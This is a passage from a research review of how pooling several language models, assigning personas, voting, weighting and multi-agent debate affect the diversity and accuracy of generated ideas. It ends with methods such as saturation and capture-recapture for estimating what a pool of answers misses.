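| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The pool contained 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. It fell short of the students by only 0.010, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it beat GPT-4 Turbo alone by just 0.007, and their confidence intervals overlap. Pooling was useful here mainly for someone who didn't know which model was the most varied. They would have done well with the pool, but if they had chosen a single model, they might have picked o3-mini, which repeatedly proposed desk organizers.

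The same figures suggest that changing models adds roughly 0.036 to the average distance between two ideas. About a quarter of the pairs in the pool come from the same model, and these are 0.736 apart on average across the four models. For the whole pool to average 0.763, ideas from different models must be about 0.772 apart. Adding more models of the same kind would raise the pool's average towards 0.772 but not above it.

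Some of that 0.036 may come from style, since each developer's models have their own typical phrasing. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for this when they compared the students with the 2023 version of GPT-4. After another model had rewritten every idea in the same neutral catalogue style, 80 percent of the diversity gap remained for the plain prompt and 90 percent for a prompt that included examples of good ideas. This is good evidence that the students' ideas differed from GPT-4's in content, but the researchers don't report the same check for the pooled models.

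### Personas, constraints and what backfired

Giving one model random personas did almost as well as pooling several models. Assigning each of 20 GPT-4o sessions a different student persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, closed 83 percent of the gap between GPT-4o with a plain prompt and the students. Random design constraints, such as that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope, closed 60 percent, and the draft-then-revise prompt closed 20 percent. Putting a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt closed only 7 percent, so random text does little unless it relates to the task. The experiment didn't combine personas with pooling.

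The personas also had to differ from each other to help. In a separate comparison, near-identical personas of first-year business students left the ideas 0.088 short of the human level, about as far as the plain prompt did. Varied student personas came within 0.029. Stranger personas did no better: unusual ones, such as a falconer, fell 0.037 short, and outlandish ones, such as a sentient cloud, fell 0.055 short. The best constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as requiring the product to fit inside a walnut shell, and came within 0.018. Impossible constraints, such as requiring it to run on happiness, fell 0.040 short.

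Personas can also make ideas less varied. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed earlier data from Boussioux and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had identified problems and proposed business solutions for a circular economy. Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons. In one, the mean similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560, compared with 0.254 for ideas from people. Each condition had only 30 ideas, and the paper doesn't explain the result.

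Giving GPT-4o the students' problems and asking for different solutions closed 64 percent of the gap. Much of that variety came from the students, so this method makes fuller use of human ideas but can't replace them. Telling the model twice in a row to make its ideas bolder lowered diversity from 0.679 to 0.575, and many of the bolder products were scented.

Whether the extra variety was worth having is less clear. The researchers didn't collect ratings for the pooled models or the personas, but in an earlier part of the study, about 20 college-age people rated each idea on whether they would buy it. Purchase intent averaged 40.4 percent for the students' ideas, 46.4 percent for GPT-4's, and 49.3 percent for GPT-4's when it was given good examples. Students supplied half of the 400 ideas but only 5 of the 40 best rated. Their ideas scored a little higher for novelty, but those furthest from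 GPT-4's tended to have lower purchase intent.

They conclude that newer models give more varied ideas, but their table shows no steady trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023, scored the same as GPT-4o, from August 2024. The newest model they tested dates from February 2025. With no persona assigned, two models from 2026 covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o in the fitness-product experiment.

### Does a longer list catch up?

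Ideas from a model cost almost nothing, so Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether generating more of them would make up for their lack of variety. They measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

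The paper calls this almost human-level coverage but gives no human figure for comparison, though one can be estimated from another of its measures. The links in the shortest tree connecting the students' ideas average 0.481, and an idea's nearest neighbour can't be further away than the link that attaches it to the tree. A thousand GPT-4o ideas therefore come about as close to a typical student idea as the other student ideas do, or slightly less close. That is a respectable result, but it takes several times as many ideas.

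All 1,000 ideas came from GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether 250 ideas from each of four models would have covered more of the students' ideas.

### Better ways to ask one model again

How someone repeats the plain prompt greatly affects diversity. GPT-4o's ideas scored 0.452 for diversity when it gave one idea in each of many independent sessions, and 0.679 when it wrote long lists. A model writing a list can avoid ideas already on it, while a model in a new session can't see its earlier answers and returns to its most likely idea. The gain of 0.227 is almost three times what personas then added.

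The fitness-product experiment supports the same conclusion. The first ideas from ten separate plain sessions covered 8.7 categories on average, while ten ideas from one session covered about 12, as estimated from the fitted slope. Lists become less varied as they go on, but they are still more varied than repeated single answers. An ensemble that compares well with single answers from one model may therefore have no advantage over asking that model for a list.

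The 2023 version of GPT-4 could hold only about 80 ideas in its context, after which it would have started to repeat itself. To get longer lists, Terwiesch and colleagues had it briefly summarize its earlier ideas, then put the summaries in the next prompt with an instruction not to repeat those ideas. Raising the temperature was less effective. Going from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's diversity from 0.618 to 0.679, and above 1 the text often became nonsense.

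Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with a probability for each. A model asked for one joke is most likely to give the most typical one, but asking for five with probabilities makes a list that includes some less typical jokes the most likely reply. This can help someone who only wants a longer list of risks, even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. The product-idea study didn't include the method, so we can't tell from its results how it compares with pooling.

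Another option is to vary the question. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. They then took a majority vote either across one model's answers to all three interpretations or across three models' answers to the same interpretation. With the GPT models, the vote across interpretations scored 1.35 percentage points below its best member, and the vote across models scored 3.73 points below. With the Llama models, the vote across interpretations scored 11.12 points above its best member, while the vote across models scored 10.53 points below.

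Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation works better than varying the model, but their evidence is weak. On one dataset, Llama 2 got between 6.6 and 9.1 percent right on each of the three interpretations, yet the vote among its answers scored 53.8 percent. A vote can be right only if at least one of the answers is right, so under the same scoring it couldn't have exceeded 23.8 percent. The researchers must have scored the votes differently from the individual answers, which probably explains much of the 11-point gain.

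The GPT comparison has a different problem: the best member of a model ensemble was often GPT-4, and it is hard to improve on GPT-4 by adding two versions of GPT-3.5. In absolute terms, GPT-4's vote across interpretations scored 77.9 and 69.7 percent on two of the three datasets, close to the 77.3 and 68.0 percent for the vote across models. GPT-4 scored higher on both, with 80.4 and 74.9 percent, when it answered the original question once.

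Reinterpretation could be more useful for open questions than these results suggest. For example, if the triage question describes only patients who walk in, asking what could go wrong "for anyone whose care depends on the software" could prompt answers about patients who arrive by ambulance. This use is plausible, but the experiment covered only yes-or-no questions.

### Why votes rarely beat the best model

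Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of two, three or four from 30 models and had each group vote on 356 multiple-choice questions. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong, so a judge who always picked a correct answer when there was one would have outscored the best member. The majority vote outscored the best member in only 9.98 percent of the groups of three.

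That figure depends on already knowing which member is best. When Kim chose the best member on half the questions and tested it on the other half, the vote won 18.7 percent of the time. On the other hand, the comparison sets three answers against one. Asking the best model three times and taking the majority might also have raised its score, so the vote could well win less often if both sides had three answers. Most of the 4,060 groups of three are also combinations nobody would choose, such as one strong model with two much weaker ones.

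A simple calculation shows why such groups lose. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time, two others are right 70 percent of the time, and all three make independent mistakes on questions with two options. A majority vote is right 86.8 percent of the time, less than the strong model alone. The weaker models help only if each is right more than 75 percent of the time, because 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, and two models with those odds together match the strong model's 9 to 1. If the weaker two always make the same mistakes, they outvote the strong model whenever they're wrong, and the vote is right only 70 percent of the time. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking customer-service answers, cites earlier work that found this in real models.

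It would be convenient to choose the voters by how diverse they are, but the usual measures mostly pick up how good they are. For two models, let *a* be the share of questions that both get right, *b* and *c* the shares that only one of them gets right, and *d* the share that both get wrong. Then

1 − mean accuracy = d + (b + c) / 2

Disagreement is b + c, and shared failure is d. Two models that are each right 95 percent of the time can disagree on at most 10 percent of the questions, while two that are each right 70 percent of the time can disagree on up to 60 percent. Ranking groups by disagreement therefore favours weak models. Kim's groups of three tended to gain less from voting when they disagreed more (rank correlation −0.67). After controlling for each group's best and average accuracy, the correlation became +0.29.

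A related measure, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, was almost perfectly correlated with average inaccuracy (0.99). Its correlation with the gain from voting went from −0.65 to +0.34 under the same control, but to just +0.09 under a more flexible one. Only shared failure kept the same sign throughout. Voting helped less the more often two models failed together, with a correlation of −0.43 after the control and between about −0.2 and −0.6 in other versions of the test.

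This makes sense, because a majority can't correct a mistake that most of its members make. But shared failure isn't much help in choosing a group. As a predictor of which groups of three would beat their best member on new questions, it ranked a winning group above a losing one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The link was also much weaker on hard questions, where people most want a second opinion.

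### Weighting the models

Giving every model an equal vote is a crude way to combine strong and weak ones. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used algorithms to learn how much weight to give each model. Fifteen models gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 older questions, then tested them on 94 whose outcomes came after every model's training data ended.

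He measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The logistic regression scored 0.241, the neural network 0.264, the plain average 0.313 and the median 0.343. Both learned methods also beat every individual model.

Answering "50 percent" to every question scores 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, and only the logistic regression did better, slightly. Anything that pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50 percent improves them, and this doesn't require diversity. Douven also found a simple formula, based on the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, that scored 0.243. However, its forecasts always stay between 27 and 73 percent, and he derived it from data that included about half of the test questions.

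The ranking of the questions is better evidence, because pulling every forecast towards 50 percent doesn't change it. The neural network ranked a question that resolved yes above one that resolved no 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent for the logistic regression and 49.8 percent for the plain average. With 94 questions, the neural network's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 77 percent, so the gain seems real, but its size is uncertain.

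Douven found that models whose errors were more independent of the others' tended to have larger weights in the logistic regression (a rank correlation of 0.48). The weights had almost no relation to the models' individual accuracy (−0.08). He concludes that the method combines information from many models and doesn't just pick out the most accurate ones. With only 15 models, however, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of statistical significance.

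Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those models lowered the combined forecast. A negative weight can help when a weak model exaggerates a strong model's mistakes, because subtracting some of the weak model's forecast removes part of the shared mistake. The weak model is then useful because its errors are correlated with the strong model's, so a large weight isn't always a sign of independence.

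It's also harder than it seems to tell which models are weak. On the first 208 questions, some of which had been settled before the models' training ended, the average forecast of the five small local models had a Brier score 35.8 percent higher (worse) than that of the ten larger commercial ones. On the 94 questions that had not been settled by then, the gap was 8.9 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th place to 6th.

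### When a weaker model is worth adding

For a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a patient gets worse within an hour, the trade-off between skill and difference can be worked out. Suppose a strong model's errors have a standard deviation of s and average out to zero. A weaker model's errors are q times as large, and the correlation between the two is r. The average of their answers has an error variance of

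s² × (1 + q² + 2rq) / 4

Asking the strong model twice gives s² × (1 + r₀) / 2, where r₀ is the correlation between its repeated answers. The weaker model is therefore the better choice if

q² + 2rq < 1 + 2r₀

Chen's error correlations are 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models. They allow only a rough calculation here, because they describe right and wrong answers instead of estimates. With these values, asking a weaker model is better than asking the strong model again if the weaker model's errors are less than 25 percent larger than the strong model's. If the correlation between the two models were 0.70, the limit would be 6 percent.

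At a correlation of 0.42, adding a second model improves on asking the strong model only once if the second model's errors are less than 36 percent larger. A second model whose errors are 30 percent larger would therefore appear to help in a test without an equal-budget baseline, even though a second answer from the strong model would have helped more.

In a union, a weaker model's answers can't outvote the strong model's, so its overall quality matters much less than whether it raises valid points that the strong model rarely raises. Suppose the strong model mentions ambulance patients in 1 percent of its runs and the weaker one in 20 percent. Ten runs of the strong model have a 10 percent chance of including them. Replacing two of those runs with the weaker model raises the chance to 41 percent. If the strong model mentions a leaked record in 20 percent of its runs and the weaker one in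 1 percent, the same swap lowers the chance of including it only from 89 to 84 percent, because the remaining eight runs of the strong model usually include it anyway.

Swapping in a weaker model isn't worthwhile when its list is mostly a worse version of the strong model's, or when its extra points are mostly wrong and someone has to read them all. A small trial can settle this for a particular question. After getting several long lists from the strong model, the user would get one more from it and one of the same length from the weaker model, shuffle the points together, and count how many from each model are both valid and new.

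## Does letting the roles discuss with each other add or remove ideas?

Discussion between personas or models tends to improve each finished answer, but it makes answers from separate sessions slightly more alike. On questions with a right answer, discussion does about as well as a vote among the same number of independent answers, but costs more.

### Where an idea can get lost

In the usual setup, the user gives a role to each of several agents (copies of a model, each with its own prompt). The agents read each other's messages and respond over several rounds. An editor, usually another call to the same model, then writes one result from the transcript. Some versions replace the editor with a vote or with a judge that picks the best answer.

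Suppose one of five agents, working alone, would mention patients who arrive by ambulance. Combining all the ideas from five independent drafts would keep that point. In a discussion, the agent may first read four messages about the waiting room and respond to those instead. If it does raise the point, it may drop it in the next round because no other agent took it up. The point may also be missing from the text passed to later steps, for instance if the editor reads only the last few rounds. The editor may also leave it out as minor. If the point has a 70 percent chance of surviving each of these four steps, it reaches the result only 24 percent of the time.

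### Five kinds of research group

Chen and colleagues tested this pipeline on research proposals. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic in AI research for four rounds, and then one of them wrote a proposal. They compared five group structures, running 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, for 1,000 proposals per structure. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which gives the effective number of distinct items in a set, and had a model grade the quality of 60 proposals per structure.

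| Group | Vendi score, all topics together | Vendi score, within a topic | Quality, out of 10 | Workability, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

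The junior groups gave the most varied proposals and the interdisciplinary experts the least varied. The experts' proposals scored highest for quality and the juniors' lowest, but the experts' lead was small, and the grader rated the juniors' proposals the most workable.

The juniors' diversity score was 74 percent higher than the experts' when all topics were pooled, but only 25 percent higher within a single topic. The second figure is more relevant to someone with one question to answer.

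Judging by Chen and colleagues' prompts, the same three experts, an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, appear to have discussed every topic, including robotics and optimization. Across all 20 topics, the most common words in the proposals' titles included "clinical", "biological" and "bio-inspired". If every group steered its topic towards medicine, proposals on different topics would look alike. This is a simpler explanation than Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the experts converged on safe generalities.

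### Is hierarchy to blame?

In the groups with a leader, the leader opened each round by assigning the two collaborators parts of the topic. The collaborators began by agreeing or paraphrasing in about 61 percent of sessions and openly disagreed in fewer than 1 percent. Their messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening. In the junior groups, the later messages had a similarity of 0.44 to the first speaker's. For example, a junior researcher discussing causal reasoning asked how anyone can check causal assumptions when the true causes are unknown, a problem nobody had assigned.

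However, the collaborators also wrote far less, about 337 words per session compared with 1,203 in the junior groups, so some of the narrowing may come from less discussion rather than deference.

Chen and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of seniority from that of hierarchy, in which three agents discussed as equals. They varied whether the agents were senior or junior and whether the instructions were directive or open-ended. Senior groups averaged 3.02 within a topic and junior groups 2.89, a small but statistically significant difference. The tone of the instructions had no significant effect. They conclude that expertise narrows the ideas only when it comes with hierarchy.

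The control does suggest that calling an agent "senior" isn't harmful in itself. But the prompts for the interdisciplinary experts don't mention a leader either, and those groups scored only 2.20. Their fixed fields may explain that score better than hierarchy does.

The data are also inconsistent. The control reuses a score of 3.09 from earlier groups of senior researchers with no distinct roles, but another comparison in the paper implies that those groups scored 1.66. If the lower figure is correct, the senior average falls to 2.30 and the result reverses. The higher figure seems more plausible because new runs at two other temperatures gave 3.39 and 3.45. Groups with a leader scored 2.79 at both temperatures, so the evidence that a leader narrows the proposals on a given topic is fairly good.

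### More agents and mixed models

Adding agents barely widened the range of proposals. The average diversity score within a topic rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Chen and colleagues divide this score by the number of agents and report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. But each session produces one proposal however many agents take part, and dividing an unchanged score by seven instead of three would have lowered the ratio to 0.44.

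Comparing group sizes at equal cost is more useful. Seven agents write more than twice as much as three, so the same budget would pay for more than twice as many three-agent sessions, each with its own proposal.

Mixing models helped more. Chen and colleagues replaced the three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with one copy each of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In a test on five topics, diversity rose 34 percent for the interdisciplinary experts and 15 percent for groups with a leader, though the 15 percent increase was not statistically significant. It fell 4 percent for junior groups, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that junior groups gain nothing from mixed models.

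Their larger test contradicts this. With junior groups on all 20 topics, mixing models raised the Vendi score from 2.76 to 3.40, with gains on 19 topics. The larger test is more convincing because it compares equal numbers of proposals, 50 per topic from mixed models and 50 from a single model. The smaller test compares 25 from mixed models with 50 from a single model, which disadvantages the mixed groups because Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of items. Neither test shows whether the three models needed to discuss their ideas, because neither has a condition in which they write proposals separately.

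### Does the discussion itself narrow the results?

All five of Chen and colleagues' structures involve discussion, so comparing them can't show what discussion adds or removes. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers gave two small open models four kinds of creative task, including scientific ideas and essays. In one condition, five agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. In another, the agents also read each other's answers and rewrote their own twice before the judge chose. They ran each method 15 times per prompt and compared the chosen answers.

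Debate lowered the Vendi score in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 8 percent, and left it unchanged in the other. Quality rose in all eight, by 2.5 to 9.4 points, though some of that gain may come from extra computation, since a debate produces 15 answers and the independent condition only five. A user who wants a few good essays might still accept slightly less diversity for better quality, but someone looking for rare risks would probably do better to keep all 15 answers.

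Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost variety to agents growing more alike within each session, but Chen and colleagues found that messages in a session became less alike over the rounds. The format may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' agents rewrite a complete answer each round, while Chen and colleagues' agents add new messages to a conversation, which leaves more room to diverge.

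Agents within each session can move further apart while the sessions' average positions move closer together. For example, on a scale from 0 for purely clinical risks to 20 for purely technical ones, two agents in one session might start at 4 and 6, and two in another at 14 and 16. If discussion moves the first pair to 7 and 11 and the second to 9 and 13, the distance within each pair doubles from 2 to 4, but the distance between the sessions' averages falls from 10 to 2. Two reports based on the midpoint of each discussion would then be similar.

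Sessions can also differ greatly from one another with no variety within them. This happens if the agents in every session quickly agree, but on a different idea each time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that variety between sessions requires variety within them, but that can't be true in general without further assumptions.

### The case for discussion

In a discussion, a critic may notice that a proposed risk is impossible, and another role may build on an undeveloped point, which independent drafts can't do. For example, if one agent mentions ambulance patients, a nurse persona might ask who enters their vital signs during the handover.

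Tests on questions with right answers show that discussion corrects errors, but so does voting without discussion. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared the two on 23 open models, using the same number of answers for each. In the debates, three agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

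| | Correct, average of four tasks |
|---|---|
| One answer | 80.4% |
| Debate | 84.4% |
| Nine independent answers and a vote | 84.8% |
| Debate between personas | 81.9% |

Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the independent answers, mainly because the agents kept rereading each other's messages. It changed 7.6 percent of the agents' answers from wrong to right and 4.0 percent from right to wrong. In a separate test with mixed-model teams, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Debate didn't beat voting there either, scoring about one percentage point lower than a vote among the same models across 80 teams of three.

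The personas in this test were unusual, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and the models were all open and mostly small. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence against using a nurse or auditor persona with a leading model. Surprisingly, sets of nearly identical personas did more harm than varied sets. If personas introduce errors, varied ones may introduce different errors, which a vote can partly remove.

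In some debates, the long transcripts also filled the model's context window, and the agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate appeared to trail independent answers by 1.8 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this problem, and by 0.1 afterwards. Someone running a long discussion about triage risks should check for the same problem, since an empty reply removes a role's contribution.

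Other comparisons are somewhat more favorable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate does slightly better than voting on average at a matched budget, with many wins and losses that cancel out. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that starting debate from a more varied set of answers and having agents state their confidence beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks.

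Diverse Multi-Agent Debate (Liu et al., ICLR 2025) is also meant to vary the starting points, but through reasoning methods instead of personas. One agent might solve a problem step by step while another starts from a general principle. The goal is to break what psychologists call a mental set, the habit of sticking with a familiar method when another would work better. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a comparison of debate methods, describes it as a way to avoid reinforcing shared errors and lists it among the methods that seek consensus, so the method is aimed at accuracy rather than coverage.

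The approach could still suit the triage question. One agent could follow a patient from arrival to treatment, while another starts from a death in the waiting room and works backwards. These different methods would lead the agents to examine different parts of the problem, which a persona's tone does not do.

### When the group drops a correct answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the loss of minority answers directly in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a small model answered hard mathematics and science questions, then revised their answers over two more rounds. Each copy saw the others' reasoning in one condition and reviewed only its own in another.

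Debate was no more accurate than solitary review and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Agents adopted the group's most common answer up to 85.5 percent of the time. In the worst case, the final vote's accuracy was 32.3 percentage points lower than the share of questions that at least one agent got right.

Lucky guesses inflate that gap on the multiple-choice questions, since at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options would be right 94 percent of the time. A group listing risks doesn't have to drop any answers.

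### Designs that try to keep both benefits

The most obvious remedy is to have each role write a draft before seeing the others'. Chen and colleagues tested this with the nominal group technique, a method from human meetings in which people write alone before they talk. The first messages were more varied than in an ordinary discussion, but the final proposals did not reliably keep that variety.

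With senior researchers, the score within a topic was 2.67 after blind drafts and 3.13 when everyone could see the full conversation from the start. Blind drafts scored lower on all 20 topics. With junior researchers, the scores were nearly equal, at 2.20 and 2.24. Results with GPT-5.1 were more mixed. Blind drafts scored 2.53, the full-conversation format 2.82 and the standard format 1.66. The paper's conclusion that blind writing consistently yields more diversity is therefore too strong. Each session had to end in a single proposal, so the drafts may well have contained more ideas than the proposals show.

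In their small brainstorming study, Straub and colleagues had a doctor persona and a virtual-reality engineer persona work separately, together, or separately first and then together. The pair covered one fewer theme whenever they talked, but talking did not change the number of themes for two agents without personas. Model graders gave the best overall scores for novelty and depth to the pair that worked separately first and then together. In one such session, the doctor combined the two fields by suggesting that body signals from the headset could trigger help when a trainee is under stress. Talking after working separately may therefore improve ideas without adding themes.

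Another option is to limit what the agents see. Chen and colleagues split agents into random subgroups that changed every round. This preserved more criticism late in the discussion, but with the reasoning model o1-mini it made the proposals less diverse.

Nguyen and colleagues had more success by showing each agent only the two answers least like its own. They also told each agent to use a particular way of thinking, such as analogy or emotional reasoning, and repeated that instruction every round. Together, these changes raised the Vendi score by 13 to 52 percent over ordinary debate, usually with little change in quality. But their main comparison didn't test these instructions without debate, so the instructions alone might have produced much of the gain.

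Some newer methods reduce the pressure to agree. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) has agents debate only the first point where their reasoning conflicts, and describes another method, Free-MAD, that does not require consensus. Both methods still aim for one correct answer.

A record of dissent would protect minority points at the editing stage, because the editor would have to list every point that any role raised, along with the objections and replies, and could remove a point only if someone had shown it to be wrong. None of the experiments above compares results with and without such a record. The closest thing to one is Straub and colleagues' system, which keeps every idea as a note on a shared whiteboard. To test the record directly for the triage software, researchers could save the roles' first drafts, have experts mark the valid risks in them, and count how many of those risks reach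 the final report with and without the record.

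## What do personas and pooled models still leave out, and how can it be found?

Pooled models produce people's common answers much more easily than the unusual ones, and the same is probably true of personas. Either kind of pool can also miss a whole line of thought, such as the risks to triage patients who arrive by ambulance. Checks that use only the pool's answers can't reveal such a gap, so finding it takes an outside source, such as people's answers or records of past failures.

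### Asking until nothing new appears

The obvious check is to keep asking until nothing new appears, a point known as saturation. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) looked for this point with GPT-4 in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* They gave the model a debatable statement, such as "It's good to be a hard worker", and used its first opinion as an example. Then they had it extend the list in steps of three, up to 20 opinions. Each opinion named the criteria behind it, such as productivity for agreeing or family time for disagreeing. GPT-4 grouped criteria with similar meanings, and the researchers counted the groups.

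GPT-4's criteria for agreeing with statements about social norms fell into a median of 8 groups, and its criteria for disagreeing fell into 7. The medians were 4 and 5 for judging whether a text was hate speech, and 20 for continuing a story. Hayati and colleagues conclude that the saturation point depends on how subjective the task is. That seems reasonable for hate speech, but the stories probably reached the limit of 20 before GPT-4 stopped producing new ideas. The researchers accept that their curves may look unfinished.

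The researchers also paid people to write as many opinions as they could. One person usually supplied fewer groups of criteria than GPT-4, but two people together often matched or exceeded it. Even when the counts are similar, the criteria can differ. On social norms, GPT-4's most frequent criteria matched people's in only about 46 percent of cases for agreeing opinions and 40 percent for disagreeing ones. The true match may be even lower, because GPT-4 also extracted the criteria from what people had written.

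In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) compared ten models' default answers with the answers they gave when repeatedly told to choose someone new. They asked for a well-known chemist, composer, computer scientist, physicist, poet or woman philosopher in six formats, such as a poem or a short biography, for a total of 36 prompts. They ran each prompt 100 times to get the default answers. They then ran another 100 rounds, each in a new conversation, with a list of everyone the model had already named and an instruction to choose someone else.

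With the exclusion list, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 88 valid names per prompt, while its default answers contained two or three names in 100 runs. All 100 of Llama 4's short articles on a physicist were about Stephen Hawking.

Gemini 3 had not run out of names even at 88. A hundred rounds can produce at most 100 names, and only 5 percent of its rounds failed to add one. Some weaker models did run out. Qwen 3 added no name in 42 percent of its rounds and averaged 31 valid names. Qwen 2.5 averaged 26, and 71 percent of the names it gave were invalid, including Aristotle, whom it listed as a woman philosopher.

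A model can also run out of new answers to one prompt while still producing many for another. With an exclusion list, GPT-4o gave 85 chemists when asked to name one, but only 5 when asked for a short story about one. Kirsten and colleagues treat the exclusion method as an approximate upper limit on what a model can produce, but repeating the story prompt without the list produced 14 chemists.

### Why a model can run out before the problem does

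Saturation shows that a particular model has run out of new answers to a particular prompt, but the problem may have many more. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. It named 763 that appear in the Human Disease Ontology, a reference catalogue, and they estimated statistically that asking again would produce no more. The catalogue lists 11,872 diseases, so the model had named only about 6 percent of them.

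Another model can reveal some of the missing answers. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases in the same test, so at least 1,014 of them were missing from Qwen's supposedly complete list. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, found the same pattern with shopping questions such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?" He asked six models 50 questions 15 times each and recorded the organizations they mentioned. Ten runs typically recovered 93 to 95 percent of what a model mentioned across all 15. Yet the six models together mentioned a median of 38.5 organizations per question, and 15 of those were each mentioned by only one model.

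That is good evidence that a second model can add items after the first has nearly stopped producing new ones. But the pool had 90 runs and each model had 15, so the comparison isn't equal. The best single model covered a median of 83 percent of the pool's organizations. Some models also wrote much longer answers, which gave them more chances to mention a rare name.

How someone asks each model for more answers affects how much pooling adds. Kirsten and colleagues compared exclusion lists with ordinary follow-up requests for "a different person" in one conversation. With ten answers to each of the 36 prompts, the two methods gave similar totals per model, averaging 130 names with exclusion lists and 136 with follow-ups. Pooled across all ten models, however, exclusion lists gave 275 distinct names and follow-ups gave 511. The researchers suggest that exclusion lists push different models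 towards the same less famous people. Someone pooling triage risks may therefore do better to ask each model "what else?" than to give it a growing list of risks to avoid.

### Estimating what is missing from the overlap

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how much is missing from both. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If 80 percent of the new batch carry a mark, the first catch was probably about 80 percent of the population. Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to inspections, using the overlap between two reviewers' lists of defects to estimate how many defects both missed.

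If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a nurse persona and a patient persona each list 20 considerations about the triage software, and 16 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. Together the personas have named 24 different considerations, so the combined list looks 96 percent complete.

But suppose there are really 60 considerations. Two independent lists of 20 would share about 7 (20 × 20 / 60) and together include about 33. The personas' lists share 16 because the same model wrote both and tends to produce the same considerations first. Their combined list covers only 40 percent of the considerations, but the formula gives an estimate that implies little is left to find.

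The size of the error depends on how closely the personas' chances of raising each consideration go together. If those chances are p for the nurse and q for the patient, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total / [1 + cov(p, q) / (mean p × mean q)]

The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive when both personas tend to raise the same considerations. In the example, each persona raises a third of the considerations on average, so the product of the means is 1/9, or 0.111. They share 16 of the 60, or 0.267, which makes the covariance about 0.156. The formula then gives 60 / 2.4 = 25. Ecologists make the same error when some animals are easy to trap, because they keep catching those animals and underestimate how many others there are.

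Real lists from a language model show how large the error can be. Kirsten and colleagues ran their exclusion method on GPT-4o with two nearly identical prompts, asking for "a well-known computer scientist" and "any well-known computer scientist". The prompts gave 79 and 77 valid names, with 52 in common and 104 distinct names in total. Capture-recapture would estimate the full number at 117, making the combined list look 89 percent complete. Wikipedia lists 708 computer scientists, and the 104 names cover at most 15 percent of them.

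Wikipedia's list is a generous standard for "well-known", so 15 percent probably makes the model look worse than it is. The 117 is better understood as an estimate of how many names GPT-4o is likely to give when asked this way, since it's hard to believe that there are only 117 well-known computer scientists.

A related estimate works with many runs instead of two lists. It uses the number of items that appeared in exactly one run (f₁) and in exactly two (f₂):

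estimated total = items seen + f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)]

If many items appear only once, others were probably missed, because an item seen once was nearly missed itself. Suppose 20 plain runs give 30 triage risks, of which 9 appear in one run and 5 in two. The estimated total is 30 + (9 × 8) / (2 × 6) = 36, so about six more risks remain to be found.

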